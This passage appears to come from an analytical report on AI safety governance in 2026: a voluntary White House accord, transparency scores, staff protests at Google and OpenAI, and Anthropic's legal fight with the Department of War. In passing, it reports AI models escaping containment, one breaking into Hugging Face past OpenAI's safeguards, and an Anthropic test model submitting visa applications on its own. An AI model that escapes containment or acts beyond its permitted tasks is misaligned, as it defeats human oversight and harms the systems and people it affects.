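| Outside auditor or evaluator | Assess independently whether the controls work | Hire one by 31 December |
| Independent board committee | Receive the reports and make sure problems are fixed | Aim to meet by 31 January to review compliance |

#### How binding it is

Trump called the Accord "morally binding". It has no legal force, because it creates no new requirements and sets no penalties. New Vision's *What's in Trump's AI deal and who has reacted?* (2026) quotes a French lawyer, Eric Barbry, who asked who would punish a company that failed to comply. But he also thought that companies couldn't simply ignore such a code while calls for regulation were growing. On this view, the moral obligation depends on the threat of regulation.

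The threat of legislation was rather faint. The signatories accepted that there might eventually be good reason to make the four layers a legal requirement. But *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that Trump had resisted calls for new safety rules and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. The Accord may have been a substitute for a law, since *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) described it as Washington's response to the summer's safety failures.

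Under the accord's text, each company hires its own auditor, and the companies meet regularly only to agree on standards and best practices. A developer would learn little from this about whether a rival was holding back, which is the information that matters most in an assurance game. The text does not provide for the companies to check each other, although Trump said they would be "policing each other", according to *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026), and Musk described it as "grading each other's homework".

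Few of the practices in the Accord were new. Deutscher (2026), in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*, noted that the signatories had already adopted several of them, and that leading developers' existing controls had not always worked. OpenAI had a mechanism to keep its models off the open internet, but the model that broke into Hugging Face bypassed it.

#### What the signatories have done since

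The government began to follow up within two weeks. It first acted after a model that Anthropic was testing submitted visa applications, according to a State Department spokesman cited in *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026). The task force told developers to report such incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (*Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, Stan, 2026). Even without a stated penalty, this is an improvement on 2023, when nobody had the job of asking whether companies were keeping their promises.

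Anyone will be able to tell in January whether a company met the December deadline for naming an auditor. Anthropic and OpenAI already have outside evaluators at work, so the requirement will test Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceXAI more. The other deadlines are less strict, because each company writes its own minimum standards, and the White House statement quoted in the Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* commits the companies only to "aim" for a board review. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, and they report to a committee of the company's own board, with no duty to publish.

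### Whether public scoring changed conduct

Wang and colleagues scored the White House commitments only once, so their study can't show whether companies improved afterwards. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, a related project whose creators include two of the same researchers, has rated developers several times on how much they disclose about their models. The average score rose from 37 out of 100 in October 2023 to 58 in May 2024, after the researchers invited companies to submit reports and many disclosed information they had previously kept private. It fell to about 40 in the December 2025 edition. The researchers had changed the criteria by then, so the fall doesn't precisely measure a change in disclosure, but companies had not sustained their earlier improvement.

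Attention raises companies' disclosure scores because a company can improve its score just by publishing a document about something it already does. Protecting model weights better costs money and slows researchers down, and the evidence that scoring led companies to do it is much weaker. Anthropic tightened its security in May 2025, but that was before the study came out, and the company's own policy required the change. OpenAI improved its containment in 2026, after its models had escaped.

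Publicity probably does some good even before anyone changes their conduct. Critics could make a specific accusation against Google only because it had signed a written pledge, and when a company publishes its tests, outsiders have a chance to find the mistakes. Scorecards may also better inform recruits and customers, and so strengthen the reputational part of m, although none of these studies measured that.

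The people who publish scores can't see inside the companies. Wang and colleagues found only one company that described a programme against insider threats, and couldn't tell whether the other fifteen lacked one or hadn't mentioned it. Six companies have promised to hire auditors, who should be able to find out, but the Accord doesn't require them to tell anyone except the board.

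## Pressure from a company's own staff

Employees know much of what an outside auditor would have to ask about. They can see whether a safety team gets the computing power it needs and whether testing finished before a release. They can also hurt the company by leaving, because frontier developers depend on a few researchers whom rivals would gladly hire.

### How the threat to leave works

Researchers change employers easily. In January 2026 several left Thinking Machines, an AI start-up that had raised about $2 billion the previous July, and some went to OpenAI, as Fortune (2026) reported. When a researcher leaves on principle, the company loses that person's skills, a rival may gain them, and the colleagues who stay wonder whether they should leave too.

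In the two-developer model, staff pressure works like a penalty for racing. Suppose again that L is 200 and m is 5, so m and the expected penalty must total at least 14 for the developer to hold when its rival holds. If racing brings a 30% chance of a staff exodus that would lower the developer's payoff by 30, the expected penalty is 9, which is just enough. If the chance is only 10%, the expected penalty is 3, the total is 8, and the developer races.

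The threat of an exodus is weakest when every developer is racing. An unhappy researcher cannot move to a more careful employer, so the chance of an exodus falls just as the total needed rises from 14 to 20. Staff can push a company to match its most careful rival, but they have less power to slow all the companies.

### What keeps employees quiet

Researchers receive much of their pay in shares, which usually become theirs only after a period of service. Leaving early can mean giving up a lot of money, and employees who stay have a financial interest in the company's growth. A company can also dismiss a critic or hire someone less troubled by the work.

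Secrecy rules limit what employees can tell outsiders. Miles Brundage, who advised OpenAI on preparing for very advanced AI, resigned in October 2024. According to Fortune (2024), he said the company had increasingly restricted what he could publish. He also thought warnings from inside the industry were often dismissed as hype, so leaving could make him more credible. In an interview with Fortune (2024), Daniel Kokotajlo, another former OpenAI researcher, described a "chilling effect" on staff who wanted to publish research on the risks of AGI.

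Resigning also removes an advocate for safety from the company. OpenAI closed Brundage's team when he left, as it had closed the superalignment team after its leaders resigned. It disbanded a successor to that team in February 2026, after 16 months, according to The Next Web. The company's research chief argued that safety work would be more effective inside the main research teams. That may be true, but a separate team with its own leader is better placed to object to a release.

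### Google and Project Maven

In 2017 the Pentagon set up Project Maven to use machine learning to find objects such as vehicles in drone footage. Google worked on it under a contract that most of its employees learned about only in early 2018. That April more than 3,000 of them signed a letter to their chief executive, Sundar Pichai, arguing that "Google should not be in the business of war". They asked him to cancel the contract and adopt a policy of never building warfare technology. More than 4,000 employees eventually signed, and about a dozen resigned.

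Google at first defended the work, saying that the software only flagged images for people to review. On 1 June the head of its cloud business, Diane Greene, told staff that Google would not renew the contract when it expired in March 2019. Less than a week later Pichai published a set of AI Principles. In them, Google ruled out weapons, surveillance that violated international norms, and other technology likely to cause overall harm or break international law. It also said it would keep working with armed forces in areas such as cybersecurity, training, and search and rescue. Google therefore partly met each of the staff's requests.

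This is a clear case of moral persuasion through staff. No accident had happened and no law was pending, and the employees objected to what their work would be used for. The immediate cost to Google was small, since Greene valued the contract at $9 million and Google's parent company, Alphabet, took in about $137 billion that year. But leaked emails showed that Google's sales staff had expected the work to grow to as much as $250 million a year.

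Google may also have lost a larger contract because of the pledge. In October 2018 it dropped out of the competition for a Pentagon cloud-computing contract worth up to $10 billion, saying it couldn't be sure the work would fit its principles. It also lacked some of the security certifications the job required, so it might not have won anyway.

Google's employees kept their company out of Project Maven, but the project continued without it. Palantir, a competing data-analysis company, became the project's best-known contractor, and by 2025 the Pentagon had raised the limit on Palantir's Maven contract to about $1.3 billion.

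#### How the pledge ended

Google returned to military work well before it changed its principles. In December 2022 it won a share of another Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $9 billion, alongside Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle. It also sold cloud services to the Israeli government. When employees held sit-ins against that contract in April 2024, Google dismissed about 50 people. The following month nearly 200 Google DeepMind employees signed a letter asking the company to end its military contracts, but it did not.

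On 4 February 2025 Google removed from its AI principles the list of applications it would not pursue, which included weapons. In a blog post explaining the change, Demis Hassabis and James Manyika, a senior executive, wrote that countries were competing for leadership in AI and that democracies should lead. They wanted companies and governments that shared democratic values to work together on AI that supported national security, among other goals. In the new principles, Google promised human oversight and respect for international law and human rights, but it no longer ruled out any type of application.

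In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. In December it launched an AI platform for its staff, with Google's Gemini as the first model available.

The pledge had lasted six years and eight months. People had already made Hassabis and Manyika's serious argument about foreign competition in 2018, when Google adopted the pledge. Google's domestic rivals had changed more since then. OpenAI had dropped its ban on military use in January 2024, and by the end of that year Meta and Anthropic were both offering models to American defence agencies. Google would have had to give up business that its competitors had decided was acceptable if it kept the pledge. Because those competitors were already seeking such business, critics would also find it harder to single Google out for taking it.

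The workforce had also changed. Alphabet had about 99,000 employees at the end of 2018 and 183,000 at the end of 2024, so at least 45% of the 2024 workforce had not worked there during the protest. Google had also cut 12,000 jobs in 2023, which made employees less confident that they could safely annoy their employer. Some Google employees still objected to military uses of AI, and in 2026 some publicly backed Anthropic in its dispute with the Pentagon, but they no longer had a written promise to hold Google to.

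### Two episodes at OpenAI

#### The staff against the board, November 2023

On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. The board controlled a nonprofit whose duty was to humanity, not investors, so in principle it could put safety ahead of profit. Within days more than 700 of about 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, which had offered them jobs, unless the board resigned and Altman returned. One signatory was Ilya Sutskever, who had voted for the dismissal. Altman was back in charge five days after the board dismissed him.

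No other staff campaign in the industry has worked as quickly or as completely. The threat to leave was believable because nearly all the staff joined it and had somewhere else to go. But the campaign removed a check on the company. Three board members whose main concern was the safety of AGI lost their seats, according to Fortune.

The staff may have had good reasons. The board explained itself poorly, and a law firm's review later found that the board had not acted out of concern about the safety of OpenAI's products or the pace of development. Employees also had money at stake, because the crisis put in doubt a planned sale of staff shares that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. There is no way to tell from the letter how many signed out of loyalty, how many out of fear for the company and how many out of fear for their shares.

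Giving in to its staff did OpenAI little harm as a business, since refusing could have left it with almost no employees. It did harm the board members and anyone who had been relying on the board to stop a dangerous project. After 2023, a director who wanted to overrule the chief executive knew that the staff might leave.

#### Exit agreements, May 2024

Six months later, publicity about departing employees changed OpenAI's conduct in the other direction. On 17 May 2024 the news site Vox reported that OpenAI asked people who left to sign an agreement never to criticise the company. The agreement also barred them from revealing that it existed, and those who refused to sign risked losing shares that had already vested. Kokotajlo had refused to sign, although he said the shares made up about 85% of his family's wealth.

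The next day Altman said he was embarrassed by the provision and had not known about it, though Vox later published company documents that included the provision and had his signature. Within a week of the first report, OpenAI was telling former employees that it would not enforce the agreements or take back vested shares.

OpenAI gave up almost nothing that helped it compete. It said it had never taken anyone's vested shares, and the change didn't delay a product or help a rival. Keeping the terms would have made hiring harder, because every researcher considering a job offer now knew about them. Moral criticism worked quickly here because dropping the terms was also in OpenAI's interest.

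The change also appears to have lasted. Three safety researchers dismissed by OpenAI in 2026 published a four-page letter about their dismissal within days. Under the old terms, publishing it would have put their vested shares at risk.

### The statement of July 2026

Each of these protests involved the staff of one company. Employees of several rival companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, but it asks less of their employers. It warns that automating AI research could speed up progress beyond people's ability to understand or control the results. It says that industry, government and society "may need the option to buy time", but that the tools for slowing the whole frontier don't yet exist. The signatories therefore ask the US government to support an international effort to develop them.

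The text asks for the ability to slow down, without saying when anyone should use it, and it doesn't ask any company to do anything. Nobody who signed it threatened to resign. News reports often described it less cautiously, as a call for a slowdown, as in the ABC7 Los Angeles headline *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026).

The statement had 1,134 names on 28 July, when *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026) covered it. The count rose to 1,171 and then to 1,386 by 19 September. An Anthropic researcher resigned and Amodei made his appeal during that last increase of 18%, so some people may have signed because of those events. The dismissed OpenAI researchers say that 394 of their former colleagues signed, which would be about 28% of the September total.

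Many of the leading names on *Pacing the Frontier* belong to executives.

| Employer | Some of the senior signatories |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | Dario Amodei, chief executive; Jared Kaplan, chief science officer |
| OpenAI | Jakub Pachocki, chief scientist; Mark Chen, chief research officer |
| Google | Shane Legg, chief AGI scientist; Anca Dragan, head of AI safety and alignment |
| Meta | Shengjia Zhao, chief scientist of Meta AI; Dawn Song, a vice-president for AI research |
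| Smaller labs | John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines; Ilya Sutskever, chief executive of Safe Superintelligence |

So many managers signed the statement that it was not much of a staff revolt. Their support made it safer to sign, so a signature is weaker evidence that the signer would sacrifice anything. But each company could also see from the list that senior people at its competitors were worried. Schulman gave this as his reason for signing, writing that the statement "helps establish common knowledge" that coordination might be necessary. In an assurance game, that knowledge raises p, the estimated chance that a rival will hold back. Schulman also wanted the labs to start designing ways to coordinate without waiting for the government.

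Employees' signatures do little to bind their employer, as Meta's case shows. The chief scientist of Meta's AI division, a research vice-president and the director of alignment all signed the statement, but Mark Zuckerberg rejected coordination in September. The statement was addressed to the government, which also did not commit to a slowdown in the White House Accord.

### A resignation at Anthropic

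On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old pretraining researcher, resigned from Anthropic after three years there and at OpenAI. He wrote on X that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, as Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reported. Senator Bernie Sanders agreed with him and said he would soon introduce a bill to pause AI development.

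Coxon gave up Anthropic shares to say this, leaving after four months, two months before the first would have vested, according to Mills (2026), in *Scoop*. He pointed out that he no longer gained from raising Anthropic's value, though he still owned shares in OpenAI. He told Mills he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead. But he worried that a company under pressure to race would eventually have to cut corners, and that "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China was helping justify the race.

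Anthropic's leaders did not dispute much of this. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science, replied that Coxon was correct and put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10%. He believed Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). Amodei said he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed, according to the blog post *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026).

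Hubinger stayed in his job and Coxon left, although they largely agreed about the danger. They differed over whether a worried person does more good inside a company that is racing. Stanciuc describes the reasoning that keeps people there as a trap, in which everyone believes the risk is real but thinks they can't stop alone. A resignation can't free anyone from this trap unless it changes what the companies expect of each other.

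Amodei published his appeal for a slower pace four days after Coxon resigned. The resignation probably affected the timing, and it drew so much attention that any of the executives would have found it awkward to stay silent. But it can't fully explain the appeal, since Amodei had signed the employees' statement in July and Anthropic had already offered to slow down if others did.

Coxon doubted that he had achieved much. At Stanford University in November, he said that the labs "only give lip service to slowing down in order to appease their employees" and avoid a mass exodus. He felt he was "still shouting into the wind", according to *Former Anthropic researcher urges AI development slowdown* (Grayson, 2026). If he was right about their motive, the labs fear losing staff enough to change what they say. Three weeks later, Anthropic announced its six-week training delay, which went slightly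 beyond lip service.

Coxon concluded that people should focus on national politics instead of protests at companies. He wanted governments to limit training to 5% of the world's AI computing power, and an international agency to monitor chips and enforce the limit. No employer could introduce these measures, however many of its staff supported them.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

At the start of October, OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, three members of its safety staff. Korbak and Balesni had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had invited to examine the incident. Wang had helped lead OpenAI's work on safety cases, and the three say she coined the term "pacing".

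OpenAI said the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*). It later told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct with several violations, but gave no details. The company also denied that the dismissals were about safety concerns or speaking out (ABC News, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*).

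The researchers Korbak, Wang and Balesni gave their own account in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* on 8 October. They deny leaking a story about OpenAI's Astra model to the press and say they dealt with outsiders only as their jobs required.

| Researcher | Reason the researcher reports being given | The researcher's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | How he communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job, and OpenAI was still writing the rules for the investigation |
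| Wang | Opening an executive's email | She had been given access for recruiting, had asked IT to remove it, and reported the accidental click within minutes |
| Balesni | Speaking too much to outside safety groups | Senior leaders knew of his work with other companies, and he removed sensitive details before sharing anything |

Balesni's work concerned an agreement between companies to keep their models monitorable, meaning that people can still follow a model's reasoning and spot bad intentions. Such an agreement requires employees of competing companies to discuss unreleased technology with each other. Confidentiality rules are meant to prevent similar discussions, so an employee working on cooperation can easily break the rules or be accused of it.

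The public evidence doesn't settle who is right. OpenAI may have had legal reasons for keeping the details private, and Wang accepts that she opened an email she should not have seen. But according to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), Balesni invited the company to send the three any specific concerns in writing and predicted that it would not. Korbak says OpenAI gave him its reason only verbally. If OpenAI had clear evidence of serious breaches, it could at least have shown the people it was accusing.

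Whoever is right, other employees who don't know what their colleagues did wrong can't tell which conversations with an evaluator are safe, and may avoid all of them. The three researchers asked OpenAI to publish clear rules for working with outside groups, keep its promise on embedded evaluators, and preserve its ability to monitor its models.

OpenAI's research leadership replied in an internal memo that it "strongly" agreed with these recommendations and that it did not dismiss people for raising concerns. The researchers had feared that the company would use their dismissal to end its work with METR, but OpenAI signed METR as one of its assessors in November, on narrower terms than Altman had promised. The protest did not get anyone's job back. It may have made it harder for OpenAI to drop METR, though the company also had its September pledges to keep.

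### Does a reputation for safety attract staff?

Amodei describes recruits telling rival companies why they chose Anthropic. His account depends on safety being a reason people choose an employer. Hiring figures are consistent with this but don't establish it. In 2025 SignalFire, a venture capital firm that tracks careers, found that engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as to move the other way. For Google DeepMind, the ratio was almost eleven to one.

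SignalFire also measured what share of each company's hires were still there two years later. Anthropic had kept 80%, DeepMind 78%, OpenAI 67% and Meta 64%. DeepMind nearly matched Anthropic without the same reputation for putting safety first. Anthropic was also younger, growing faster and offering shares that were rising quickly in value, any of which might attract an engineer from DeepMind.

A better test would look at what happens after a company's safety reputation suddenly changes. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause in February 2026, and OpenAI dismissed its safety researchers that October. If reputation matters, job applications and departures should then have shifted relative to other labs, especially among safety researchers. Nobody has published these figures. The companies have them, and Amodei could strengthen his claim considerably by releasing Anthropic's.

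Departures at OpenAI are hard to interpret for the same reason. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* reports that twelve executives left the company in the first part of 2026. One left to start something new and another stepped down because of illness. At least seven OpenAI researchers had gone to Meta the year before, and Meta's framework and public grades suggest they weren't looking for a more cautious employer.

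### When staff pressure works, and for how long

Staff have won when their employer could grant a request at once and refusing looked more damaging than agreeing. Google could let a $9 million contract lapse, and OpenAI could stop enforcing an exit agreement. Altman's return was a far bigger concession, but the board faced losing almost all of OpenAI's staff. Staff have had less success with requests that affect the pace of development. The superalignment team needed computing power that product teams also wanted, and its leaders complained inside OpenAI but didn't get it. None of these campaigns made a frontier developer delay a model that its managers wanted to release.

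Employees would find it harder to unite behind a slowdown than they did behind Altman. In 2023 they had reasons of principle, loyalty and money to want him back. A long pause would reduce the value of employees' shares, particularly at a company about to go public. The employees most worried about safety are the most likely to have resigned already, which leaves a workforce more comfortable with racing.

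A concession tends to last if nobody gains much by reversing it. OpenAI would annoy potential recruits by bringing back its old exit terms and would gain little. Google gave up more business each year by keeping its weapons pledge, as the military market grew and rivals entered it, while the people who had demanded the pledge left or became a smaller part of the workforce. Putting the pledge in writing probably delayed its removal, because Google had to remove it publicly, but by the time it did, employees could no longer punish the company.

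Automation may weaken staff pressure further. Coxon told Stanford students that people with technical skills had about a year left to contribute at a frontier lab before self-improving AI took over the work. That may happen later than he predicted, but a company that can replace departing researchers with its own models has less reason to fear their leaving. The few people still needed to supervise those models might each have more power than any researcher has now, but the company could more easily choose them carefully and pay them well.

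## When a government punishes a developer's ethical limits

Google gave up its weapons pledge as the military market grew and rivals entered it. A year later, Anthropic kept two limits on military use while its customer, the US government, threatened to punish it for them. A government can do more to a company than a competitor can, so the threat of government punishment is a harder test of moral restraint than the loss of sales or staff.

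### The contract and the two limits

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. The Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense, had an agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million over two years. The fullest account of how the two fell out is *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), in which Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out the undisputed facts.

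Anthropic's terms for the department were already looser than those for ordinary customers. They allowed offensive cyber operations, analysis of foreign intelligence and some intelligence collection. They prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which an AI system picks a target and attacks it without a person deciding. Anthropic couldn't see what the department asked Claude to do and had no technical means of enforcing its terms. The department had accepted both prohibitions for two years and had given the company a top-secret facility clearance.

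In autumn 2025 the department wanted Claude on its new internal AI platform. It told Anthropic to drop its restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept those two.

Amodei objected to autonomous weapons mainly on practical grounds. He thought Claude was not reliable enough to fight without human control, an objection that could weaken as models improve. His objection to surveillance went further, because he thought AI made possible kinds of spying on Americans that existing law was not written to address. Amodei said in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (26 February 2026) that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" give the department what it wanted.

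### What the government did

Two days earlier the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, had met Amodei and given him a deadline of 5 p.m. on 27 February. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said that other vendors had never raised them. If Anthropic refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might sabotage government systems. Or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the limits, which would treat Claude as essential even though the first threat treated it as a danger to national security.

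On the afternoon of the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced the designation about an hour later. He added that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. Taken literally, the ban would have covered Amazon and Google, which supply much of Anthropic's computing power and also have military contracts.

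A narrower formal letter arrived on 4 March. In *Where things stand with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) said it applied only to customers' use of Claude as a direct part of their contracts with the department. On the morning the letter arrived, Emil Michael, the under secretary negotiating for the department, emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close". Two days earlier, Michael had called Anthropic hostile and an unacceptable threat in his memo justifying the designation.

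### Two courts, two answers

Hegseth had relied on two different statutes, so Anthropic challenged him in two courts.

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Whose sabotage the law covers | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Court | Federal district court in northern California | Federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit) |
| While the case was pending | Judge suspended the designation on 26 March | Court refused on 8 April to suspend it |
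| Ruling | Unlawful, 27 August | Lawful, by two votes to one, 25 September |

Lin concluded that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for publicly criticising it. Michael had complained in a memo of the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press", and the government had dropped its early claim that Anthropic could interfere with Claude during an operation. Lin also struck down Hegseth's ban on contractors' other dealings with Anthropic because the statute did not authorise it.

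The majority in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) thought the department had good reason to worry. Anthropic trains Claude to follow principles the company has written, and Claude had sometimes refused government users' requests. There had also been a dispute over whether Anthropic's terms allowed the use of Claude in an overseas operation. Lin had given such incidents less weight. Claude refused one agency's requests because the agency was using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic worked promptly to fix the problem. The dispute over the operation began with an executive's remark to a contractor, and Amodei told the department that Anthropic had no objection.

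The judges also disagreed about motive. According to the majority's reasoning, reprinted in Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026), Anthropic had argued for limits on AI since its founding, but the department kept buying from it and acted only when the company refused a contract term. This would mean that the government punished the ethical limit itself. If Lin is right that the government was instead punishing Anthropic's public argument for the limit, the company might have avoided punishment by refusing quietly.

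The order of events can't show whether the department was responding to Amodei's refusal or to his criticism, because his statement of 26 February was both. The department's years of tolerance support the majority's view, but Michael's friendly email supports Lin's, since an official who really feared sabotage would probably not have been about to sign a new contract.

Together, the two rulings exclude Anthropic from the department's own work but leave it free to deal with civilian agencies, and with military contractors on other business. The department intended to finish removing Claude by 30 September, according to Outlook Business' *A US judge has blocked the Pentagon’s designation of Anthropic*. On 13 October Anthropic asked all the judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot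 Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that it would agree to the rehearing, citing three major cases since 2018 in which it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive. The government was expected to appeal against Lin's ruling, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026).

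### Who should decide how an army uses AI

The government's argument is about democracy as well as security, since voters can remove a president but not a supplier's chief executive. The America First Policy Institute (AFPI), a think tank close to the Trump administration, argues that a company may criticise the government or decline its business, but may not make itself part of military systems while keeping "a private veto over lawful operations". Commanders also need to know beforehand that a tool will work. Michael said that in December 2025 Anthropic told the department it would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of the limits. If that is accurate, it is the government's strongest evidence, because no commander would want to call a supplier during a battle.

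The principle also protects people who share Anthropic's views. Another supplier might use its terms to impose values they would hate. An army that bought from ten companies could also end up bound by ten sets of company rules.

Anthropic replied that it agreed about who makes military decisions. It had never objected to a particular operation, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier. A supplier that the department can replace has little power to veto its decisions. Anthropic's point about surveillance law is also an argument about democracy, because if Congress never considered what AI can do with Americans' data, "all lawful uses" may include things that no elected body chose to allow. The government could answer that Congress should then change the law, and that a company shouldn't try to do so by contract. But Anthropic can accept that and still decline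 to sell the service until Congress acts.

*Anthropic and the DoW*, a commentary written as the deadline approached, calls it "perfectly legitimate" for the department to end the contract but sees no reason to go further. This seems right. The principle that elected officials decide how to fight justifies buying from someone else, but not barring a contractor that makes aircraft parts from using Claude for its payroll.

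### What the rivals agreed to

Two years earlier, in January 2024, OpenAI had removed the ban on "military and warfare" uses from its usage policy. It kept a rule against using its models to develop weapons or hurt people, and said it wanted to allow national security work such as cyber defence. By the end of that year it was working with Anduril, a weapons maker, on defences against drones.

On 27 February 2026, hours after the department said it would cut ties with Anthropic, OpenAI announced its own agreement for classified work. Altman said that OpenAI shared Anthropic's two limits and that the department had accepted them. But the contract language OpenAI published was weaker. It permitted "all lawful purposes" and ruled out autonomous weapons only where law or department policy already required human control. After heavy criticism, Altman conceded that the deal had looked opportunistic,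 and within days the two sides added a clause against intentional domestic surveillance of Americans.

Press reports describe the other two agreements. xAI accepted the department's standard for classified systems shortly before Anthropic's deadline, and Google signed in April.

| Developer | General permission | Mass surveillance of Americans | Autonomous weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (refused terms) | Lawful uses, with two exceptions | Prohibited | Prohibited |
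| OpenAI | All lawful purposes | No intentional surveillance | Prohibited where law or policy already requires human control |
| Google | Any lawful government purpose | Described as not intended without proper human oversight | Described as not intended without proper human oversight |
| xAI | All lawful uses | No separate limit reported | No separate limit reported |

Two of the three rivals adopted some of Anthropic's wording, but the department gave up little by agreeing to it. A limit that repeats existing law adds no new restriction, and the department can rewrite its own policies. Google's contract reportedly gives the company no right to veto a lawful operation.

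OpenAI's best reply is that contract clauses matter less than technical control. It said its models would run only in the cloud, behind safety filters that it operates, with cleared OpenAI staff involved. Anthropic had no comparable way of enforcing its terms. If the filters work and the department can't have them removed, OpenAI's arrangement could restrain the department more than a stricter clause that nobody can check. Amodei called the arrangement "safety theater" in an internal memo that leaked, and later apologised for the memo's tone. He had just lost the business to OpenAI, which is a reason to discount his opinion somewhat, but outsiders can't test whether the filters work.

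Anthropic's rivals gave it some support but also took the business. Altman publicly opposed the designation and asked the department to offer every developer the terms OpenAI had. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic in a personal capacity, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Its record of the Washington case lists no brief from a rival company itself. Meanwhile, OpenAI and others were preparing to replace Anthropic in parts of the government, TechSpot reported from documents in the California case.

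### Whether customers made up for the loss

Consumers reacted at once. The app analytics firm Sensor Tower estimated that US uninstalls of ChatGPT rose 295% from 27 to 28 February. Downloads of Claude rose 37% on 27 February and another 51% the next day, and Claude became the most downloaded free iPhone app in the United States.

These figures sound larger than they are. If one user in a thousand deletes an app on a normal day, a 295% rise brings that to about four in a thousand. Deleting an app doesn't cancel a subscription, and only OpenAI knows how many paying customers left. Anthropic also advertised heavily that month, so some of the new users might have come anyway.

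Business customers matter more to Anthropic, and more than a hundred of them contacted the company with doubts about being associated with it. One partner with a multi-million-dollar contract switched to a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. An investment firm associated with Donald Trump Jr. abandoned a planned investment worth hundreds of millions of dollars, according to Wikipedia's *Anthropic–United States Department of Defense dispute*. Refusing the government therefore improved Anthropic's reputation with the public but damaged it with companies that depend on the government.

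Anthropic's revenue kept growing, from an annual rate (a recent month's revenue times 12) of $14 billion in February to more than $30 billion in early April, by the company's own figures. The lost agreement was worth at most $100 million a year, so extra business equal to 0.7% of the February figure would have replaced it. Reputation could easily have brought in that much. But Anthropic was already growing very fast before the dispute, largely because programmers liked its models, and the revenue figures don't separate customers who admired the refusal from customers who wanted the product.

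The revenue lost under the full punishment would have been much harder to replace, and a court did more than Anthropic's customers to spare it the worst of that loss. Anthropic told the court that it could lose "multiple billions of dollars" of revenue in 2026. Even $2 billion would have been 14% of the February rate. Government lawyers pointed out that the company's valuation had risen since the designation, and Lin answered that her order had suspended most of the measures from 26 March.

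Even so, this is the clearest case of a frontier developer accepting a large risk for an ethical limit. When Amodei refused on 26 February, he knew about the threat and had no injunction to protect Anthropic from it. He held to the limits in the same week that Anthropic dropped its promise to pause. The two decisions can be reconciled, because pausing would have taken Anthropic out of the race, while refusing two military uses left it free to sell its models for other purposes.

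### The shutdown in June

Anthropic also had to keep two of its newest models, Fable and Mythos, off the market for a time before an agreement with the administration in June. TechSpot links the shutdown to security concerns and says the agreement was separate from the lawsuit and did not resolve it. The episode is therefore poor evidence about what happens to a company that keeps ethical limits. But it does suggest that the government can influence whether a developer sells a model at all, and a developer that knows this has more reason to avoid disputes with the government over other issues.

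### A limit that one company keeps

A government that wants to use AI in a way one developer forbids needs only one other developer to agree. Suppose three rivals could do the work and each is independently 90% likely to refuse. The chance that all three refuse is 0.9³, or 73%, so the government has a 27% chance of finding a supplier. If each is only 50% likely to refuse, that chance rises to 88%. Hegseth already knew other vendors' position in February, when he told Amodei in person that they had raised no such concerns.

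Anthropic's refusal therefore kept Claude out of the two uses but did not stop the department from looking elsewhere. It probably also had some effect on other developers' terms. OpenAI added its surveillance clause after critics used Anthropic's limits as a standard for judging its contract. Outsiders cannot tell whether the clause has changed what anyone does, because the work is classified.

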